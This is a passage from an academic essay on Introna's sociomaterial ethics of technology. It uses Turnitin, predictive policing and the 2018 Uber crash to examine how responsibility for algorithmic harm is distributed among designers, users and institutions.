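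The investigator begins by tracing how affordances, identities, practices and discourses sustain each other. She then asks why those particular ones came to seem legitimate. In the Turnitin case, this means asking how students came to see education as something they buy, why universities assess them by essay, and why plagiarism became a problem that seemed to need software. Introna cites his studies of search engines, cash machines and facial recognition as earlier examples.

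Reformers should then work on all four elements at once. Introna accepts value sensitive design's advice to build values into artefacts, and he wants software whose workings people can see. He also wants new practices and identities and, most importantly, new discourses that would make them legitimate. He doesn't say what this would mean for a university that uses Turnitin. Such a university might, for example, publish what the software can't detect, ask students for drafts, and reconsider how much of a degree should depend on essays.

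Introna rightly calls his analysis brief and incomplete, since two dictionary entries and some remarks about fees do not explain how plagiarism became a problem for universities. But they show the kind of question his method leads researchers to ask, such as why universities set so many essays, which a test of the software's accuracy would not prompt anyone to ask.

In the 2016 article, Introna takes the history further back, citing a classicist's argument that the Roman poet Martial could complain of plagiarism only because booksellers had turned poems into merchandise. He also draws on another of Foucault's ideas, governmentality, which concerns how institutions lead people to govern themselves. Turnitin reduces an essay to a single percentage, and Introna argues that people then adjust to the number. One professor he quotes prefers scores between 20 and 35 per cent, because footnotes and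 quotations raise the score and a very low one suggests too few of them. A student on an internet forum asks whether 57 per cent means trouble. Other students paid Turnitin $7.95 to check a paper before they handed it in. Introna concludes that students come to think of good writing as text that the software can't match to anything.

With this claim, Introna explains how a technology might change people and not only their roles, which he didn't do in his camera example. But his evidence is a few forum posts, some remarks by professors and a testimonial from the company's website, so we can't tell from it how many students think this way.

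### Does the case need intra-action?

Most of the case makes sense without intra-action, if we assume that students, teachers and software exist separately. The designers wrote a program that finds long identical passages, non-native writers tend to copy longer passages, and busy teachers treat a percentage as proof of plagiarism. Together, these facts would explain an unfair result that nobody intended. Johnson could accept this explanation, and so could a supporter of value sensitive design, who might respond with a clearer report, better training and a rule against punishing anyone on a score alone.

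Introna says that the teacher's intention to be fair turns into unfairness, which he calls a reversal of intentionality. But a doctor who unknowingly prescribes a contaminated drug also harms the patient she means to help, and nobody infers that she and the drug have no separate existence. Introna adds that we can't describe what the software makes possible without mentioning identities, practices and discourses, which may be true but is only a point about description.

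Introna can make a better argument from the word "plagiarist". Whether a patch-writer has plagiarised depends partly on where academics draw the line between paraphrase and copying, and they draw it in different places. Roig's *Avoiding plagiarism, self-plagiarism, and other questionable writing practices* quotes one guide that counts changing a few words as plagiarism. It also quotes the American Psychological Association's 2001 manual, which describes paraphrase as summarising a passage, or rearranging a sentence and changing some of its words, with credit to the source. If teachers begin to draw the line where Turnitin's colours change, the software helps to determine what plagiarism is as well as who gets caught.

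An inter-actional theorist can also accept that Turnitin changed the standard for plagiarism, since people often let a measuring device set their standards. But she might be slower to notice the change if she began by asking how accurately Turnitin detects plagiarism, because that question takes the standard for granted. Testing whether the standard changed would require comparing how misconduct panels judged similar essays before and after their universities bought the software, and Introna has no such comparison.

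## Who is responsible when an algorithm or autonomous system does harm?

Suppose a university punishes an innocent student because her teacher trusted a Turnitin score. In his 2014 chapter, Introna distributes agency across the whole practice. He accepts that societies have very good reasons to hold human beings responsible, and he never argues that anyone should blame the software. But he gives no rule for deciding whether the teacher, the university or the company should answer for the punishment.

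These positions are consistent, since people often decide who must answer for a harm without asking where the action originated. For example, parents may pay for a window their child broke. But if so, it is unclear what a theory of agency contributes to questions of responsibility.

### Marks on bodies

Introna starts from Barad, who writes that "objectivity means being accountable to marks on bodies". In a physics experiment, the body is a piece of equipment, and the mark might be the spot an electron leaves on a photographic plate. Introna extends the phrase to students, for whom a finding of misconduct would be such a mark. Barad also holds that we are responsible for the world because it builds up from practices we help to shape, even though we can't shape it as we please. Introna infers that we should still take partial agency seriously, and that we should closely examine particular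 practices of design and use because nobody controls them completely.

The phrase conflates two kinds of accountability. A physicist is accountable to the spot on the plate in that she must not report something else, but a university that wrongly damages a student's record owes the student more than an accurate description of the damage. Barad's remark about shaping practices partly fills this gap, but teachers, administrators, programmers and even other students all help shape plagiarism detection, and the remark doesn't establish which of them owes this student anything.

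The teacher who means to be fair but produces an unfair result is a hard case. Introna says most teachers don't know they are contributing to the unfairness. On a view that goes back to Aristotle, we are to blame only for what we control and understand, so the teacher's ignorance partly excuses her until somebody shows her what the software misses. The university has less of an excuse, because it could have run a small test like Introna's before relying on the scores. Introna doesn't divide responsibility this way, though his account leaves room for it.

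### The four-part programme

Introna proposes changing affordances, identities, practices and discourses together. He wants better-designed software and a public debate about which technologies the public should have. He also wants people to ask what sort of "cyborgs" (humans whose lives are bound up with technology) they are becoming, and he prefers "whole" identities to narrow ones such as "gadget people". The new practices should be more mindful and caring.

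Introna wants reformers to work on all four because any intervention may change the people involved in ways nobody expected. He says even choosing between a car, a bus and a bicycle makes someone a person who does or doesn't care about the environment. He concludes that nobody can settle the ethics of such practices once and for all.

Introna grants that the programme is incomplete and open to dispute. Its biggest weakness as an account of responsibility is that it places nearly every demand on "we". A university, a software company and a regulator could all ignore the programme without failing in a duty that Introna had given any of them. Changing everything at once also makes it harder to learn which change helped, as when a university replaces its software, essay assignments and misconduct rules in the same term.

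### Hanson and the knife

The anthropologist Allan Hanson is much more willing than Introna to give artefacts a share of responsibility, since he assigns it to the whole combination of people and artefacts that carries out an act. He argues in Kroes and Verbeek's collection that when a man stabs a woman, the man and the knife together are responsible. He applies the same reasoning to Eurotransplant, a computerised system for allocating donated organs among several European countries, and holds the designers, operators, hardware and software as a whole responsible for its allocations.

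Hanson thinks that although a knife can't intend anything, a man and a knife together can act intelligently, provided that the combination includes a rational human being. He answers the objection that nobody punishes the knife by pointing out that people have punished objects. After medieval uprisings, the authorities sometimes flogged the bells that had summoned the rebels. When a friend of Hanson's brother broke a leg on the Hansons' toboggan, the boy's father came round with an axe to destroy it. Hanson also argues that punishment can't be what makes someone responsible, because a court decides on guilt before it decides on a sentence.

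Hanson is right about the order of a trial, but the knife isn't a defendant in either phase. He also accepts that rewards and punishments make sense mainly for the human parts of a combination, so it is hard to see what we would do differently if we decided that the hardware was responsible too. But he raises an awkward question for anyone who assigns responsibility only to humans, because when Eurotransplant allocates a kidney, there may be no person who made that particular decision.

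### Attributed, made and taken

Introna returned to responsibility in *Rethinking Responsibility in the Digital Age*, an article he wrote with de Vaujany, Leclercq-Vandelannoitte and two others, published in *MIS Quarterly* in December 2025. They argue that the traditional idea of responsibility assumes short chains of cause and effect, in which an intention, an act and its consequences lie close together. Digital systems often stretch these chains. For example, a harmless post on X may circulate years later in a different context and make the person who wrote it look like a racist.

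The authors draw on the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur's concept of imputation, which means attributing an action to the one who did it. On their reading, we impute actions by telling stories that connect events and give people parts in them. We can also impute actions to ourselves. Ricoeur's main example is the promise, since someone who makes a promise today agrees to answer for it as the same person tomorrow.

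De Vaujany and colleagues distinguish three ways people become responsible. A third party, such as a judge, attributes responsibility by looking back and deciding who caused a harm. A system makes people responsible by giving them roles that carry duties. Turnitin, for example, makes teachers into detectors of copying and students into producers of "original" text. People take responsibility when they look ahead and accept that something is theirs to deal with, whether or not anyone has told them to.

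The idea that responsibility is made develops the 2014 chapter most directly, because it explains how people acquire duties that nobody deliberately gave them. Teachers can then ask whether they should have those duties, since checking scores takes time away from teaching students to write.

The article also discusses the risks of distributing responsibility more openly than the chapter does. The authors warn that theories of this kind, including Hanson's, may end in an "unactionable blur" because they don't settle how to divide responsibility in practice. Yet in their conclusion they say their own intention "was not to identify who is responsible for what". They want to show how complex responsibility is, so that more people will feel compelled to take it. They still consider it necessary to attribute responsibility, for example when someone uses social media to incite violence. Their advice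 to designers includes value sensitive design, which Introna had used in 2014 as an example of the view he opposed.

### Predictive policing

One of the article's examples is predictive policing, in which developers train software on past crime records to forecast where crime is likely to happen. Police then patrol the predicted hotspots more often, detect more crime there and add it to the records, which seems to confirm the forecast. De Vaujany and colleagues object that these records measure how police respond to what they perceive as crime, and may not reflect the underlying pattern of offending.

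Suppose two districts, North and South, each have 100 drug offences a year, and police detect one offence for every two patrols. With 60 patrols in North and 40 in South, they record 30 offences in North and 20 in South. Predictive policing software ranks North as the greater risk, so the police move to 80 patrols in North and 20 in South. The next year they record 40 offences in North and 10 in South. North now seems to have four times as much drug crime, although only the patrols have changed. The effect would probably be weaker for burglary, because victims often report burglaries whether or not a patrol is nearby.

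The paper uses the example mainly to show how a system creates responsibility. It argues that predictive policing helps produce the crime and criminals it appears merely to find, and that it can criminalise whole communities. We might add that it gives officers a role too. An officer sent to a hotspot is there to find crime, and may feel that she has failed if she comes back with nothing.

They don't attribute responsibility in this example, but doing so isn't difficult. If officers injured an innocent man in North while stopping him, an investigator would ask whether they had grounds for the stop, who chose to train the software on patrol records, whether the vendor warned the police about the feedback, and who kept the system running after learning of it. These are traditional questions about control and knowledge, and several people may be at fault.

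De Vaujany and colleagues want people to take responsibility by rejecting the story that objective software should replace faulty humans, and by bringing human judgement back in. They don't say what anyone in a police force should do. A police chief could, for instance, promise to compare the forecasts with surveys of drug use, which don't depend on where officers patrol, and to publish the results. Residents could then hold her to that promise, which fits Ricoeur's idea well.

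### The Uber crash

Introna's chapter doesn't discuss autonomous vehicles or weapons. Two of his co-authors on the 2025 article, François-Xavier de Vaujany and Aurélie Leclercq-Vandelannoitte, have since written about a self-driving car in *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026). Introna did not co-write that piece, and its recommendations are theirs.

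In 2018, a self-driving Uber struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver behind the wheel, and Uber halted its autonomous-vehicle programme. De Vaujany and Leclercq-Vandelannoitte say the official investigation documented problems with design, safety culture and regulation at length, but these problems received little attention afterwards in public or in court. They recommend that organisations reconstruct the whole story of a failure, share ownership of it instead of looking for a culprit, and make such reflection routine.

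Their best evidence is Boeing. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, the company dismissed its chief executive, but its quality and safety failures continued, and in 2024 a door plug blew off one of the planes in flight. This shows that removing one person may leave the causes of an accident in place. It doesn't show that the chief executive was blameless, or that looking for people at fault was a mistake.

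Accidents with several culprits are nothing new. A driver can fail to watch the road while her managers fail to check that she is watching it, and neither failure excuses the other. Yet the authors also take the inability to name a single culprit in Tempe as a sign that our understanding of responsibility must change profoundly.

De Vaujany and Leclercq-Vandelannoitte concede that their process can't replace legal obligations and that organisations could use it to diffuse or obscure accountability, especially when leaders control the story. That risk is important because leaders are the people they are advising. They cite airlines that convene panels after automation failures to learn lessons without assigning blame. Staff probably do speak more freely to a panel that can't punish them, but a court still has to decide whether anyone broke the law, so the process makes most sense alongside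 a legal inquiry.

### Responsibility for humans only

Johnson, whose view of computers Introna opposes, returned to the subject with Merel Noorman in Kroes and Verbeek's collection. Their starting point is surprisingly close to Introna's, and they cite his chapter as an argument for seeing how artefacts and humans constitute each other. They apply Johnson's earlier point that artefacts are abstractions to the refrigerator, which needs power stations, grocery shops and people who pay their electricity bills to work. But they don't think this makes the refrigerator responsible for anything.

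Johnson and Noorman distinguish delegating a task from delegating responsibility. A writer who hires a literary agent delegates both, since the agent uses her own judgement and can be asked to justify the contract she negotiated. A clock is given only a task. If its hands run backwards, we say it is broken and look for the person who made it badly or failed to maintain it. Johnson and Noorman worry that if we extend moral agency to a whole system of people and machines, responsibility may end up "everywhere and nowhere".

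Their distinction doesn't count against Introna's 2014 chapter, which never transfers responsibility to software, but it does expose an ambiguity in the 2025 article, which calls the algorithms that select social media posts "responsible" for producing engagement. The best reply is that the word here describes a role in the system rather than assigning blame. But then it means something different when the article applies it to a person in court, and a company could exploit the ambiguity.

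Brey (2014), another contributor to the volume, avoids this problem in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* by using the term "moral factor" for anything that helps to determine a moral outcome or influences someone's moral behaviour. A speed bump is an intentional moral factor in safe driving, and a pothole that happens to slow cars down is an accidental one. Brey would study the whole network behind an outcome and then assign responsibility only to the humans in it. To learn whether a surveillance system protects privacy, for example, he would examine the cameras, software, operators, their rules and the room where they watch the images.

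Brey's method gives reformers much of what Introna wants without a new theory of agency. Introna could answer that it may overlook how surveillance changes people's idea of privacy, the standard Brey uses to judge the system. But Brey could add that change to his list of effects. More seriously, Brey has no rule for dividing responsibility either. He says that analyzing each person's role can help us assign it, but two people can agree completely about the roles and still disagree about who is to blame.

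Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers, also in Kroes and Verbeek's collection, come closer to such a rule. They define an action scheme as the actions open to someone in a given situation and how attractive each one is. Artefacts change action schemes, as when a speed bump makes fast driving less attractive. The driver remains responsible for how she drives, but the people who designed or installed the bump have a "second-order responsibility" for changing her action scheme. Similarly, Turnitin's designers would have second-order responsibility for a colour code that makes it easy to accept a green score without opening the report.

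Illies and Meijers think we should blame a murderer, not the combination of the murderer and his pistol. If an artefact behaves in ways its user couldn't have expected, the user may be less responsible, but the artefact doesn't become responsible instead. A designer who could have foreseen the problem may be partly responsible, and some harms may be nobody's fault.

Hanson's question about Eurotransplant is harder for them to answer, because they need someone with first-order responsibility for each decision. They could reply that the people who adopted the allocation rules decided in advance how to treat every patient of a certain kind. That seems right for fixed rules. It is less convincing for software that learns its rules from data, although somebody still decides to use that software and keep it running.

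### Who must explain, repair or pay?

The main practical worry about Introna's approach is that companies could use it to escape responsibility. Heilbrunn (2026), in *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, treats the change in responsibility as the deeper problem with rule by algorithm, beyond transparency and ethical oversight. After a crash, a carmaker might argue that the car, the driver, the road and the regulations together caused the harm. Even if this were true, it would not help the victim's family get compensation.

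Introna has a good reply, which is that identifying more causes doesn't have to reduce anyone's responsibility. If two people push a car off a cliff, each is fully to blame. But this reply depends on a principle about shared wrongdoing that his account of agency doesn't supply. An opponent who thinks only humans have agency could give the same reply.

The man injured in North would want someone to explain why officers stopped him, correct any police record of the stop, and pay for his treatment. Introna's approach helps with the content of the explanation, which would cover the patrol records and the software as well as the officer's decision. But it doesn't determine whether the police or the vendor must provide that explanation, or who must correct the record or pay.

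The law can decide who is responsible for harm without a theory of where agency lies. In many countries, a manufacturer has to pay for injuries from a defective product even if nobody there was careless, partly because the company is better placed than its customers to prevent defects and insure against them. This fits Introna's view that we allocate responsibility to people for practical reasons. But who pays then depends entirely on those reasons, and he doesn't say what they are or how to weigh them.

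Introna's approach is more useful for preventing the next injury. A court could award the man damages while the software kept sending officers to his street. To stop that, someone has to discover that the patrols are producing the records that justify them, and perhaps that officers make needless stops because their managers judge them by arrests. The police could then change the data and the arrest targets before anyone settles who was to blame.
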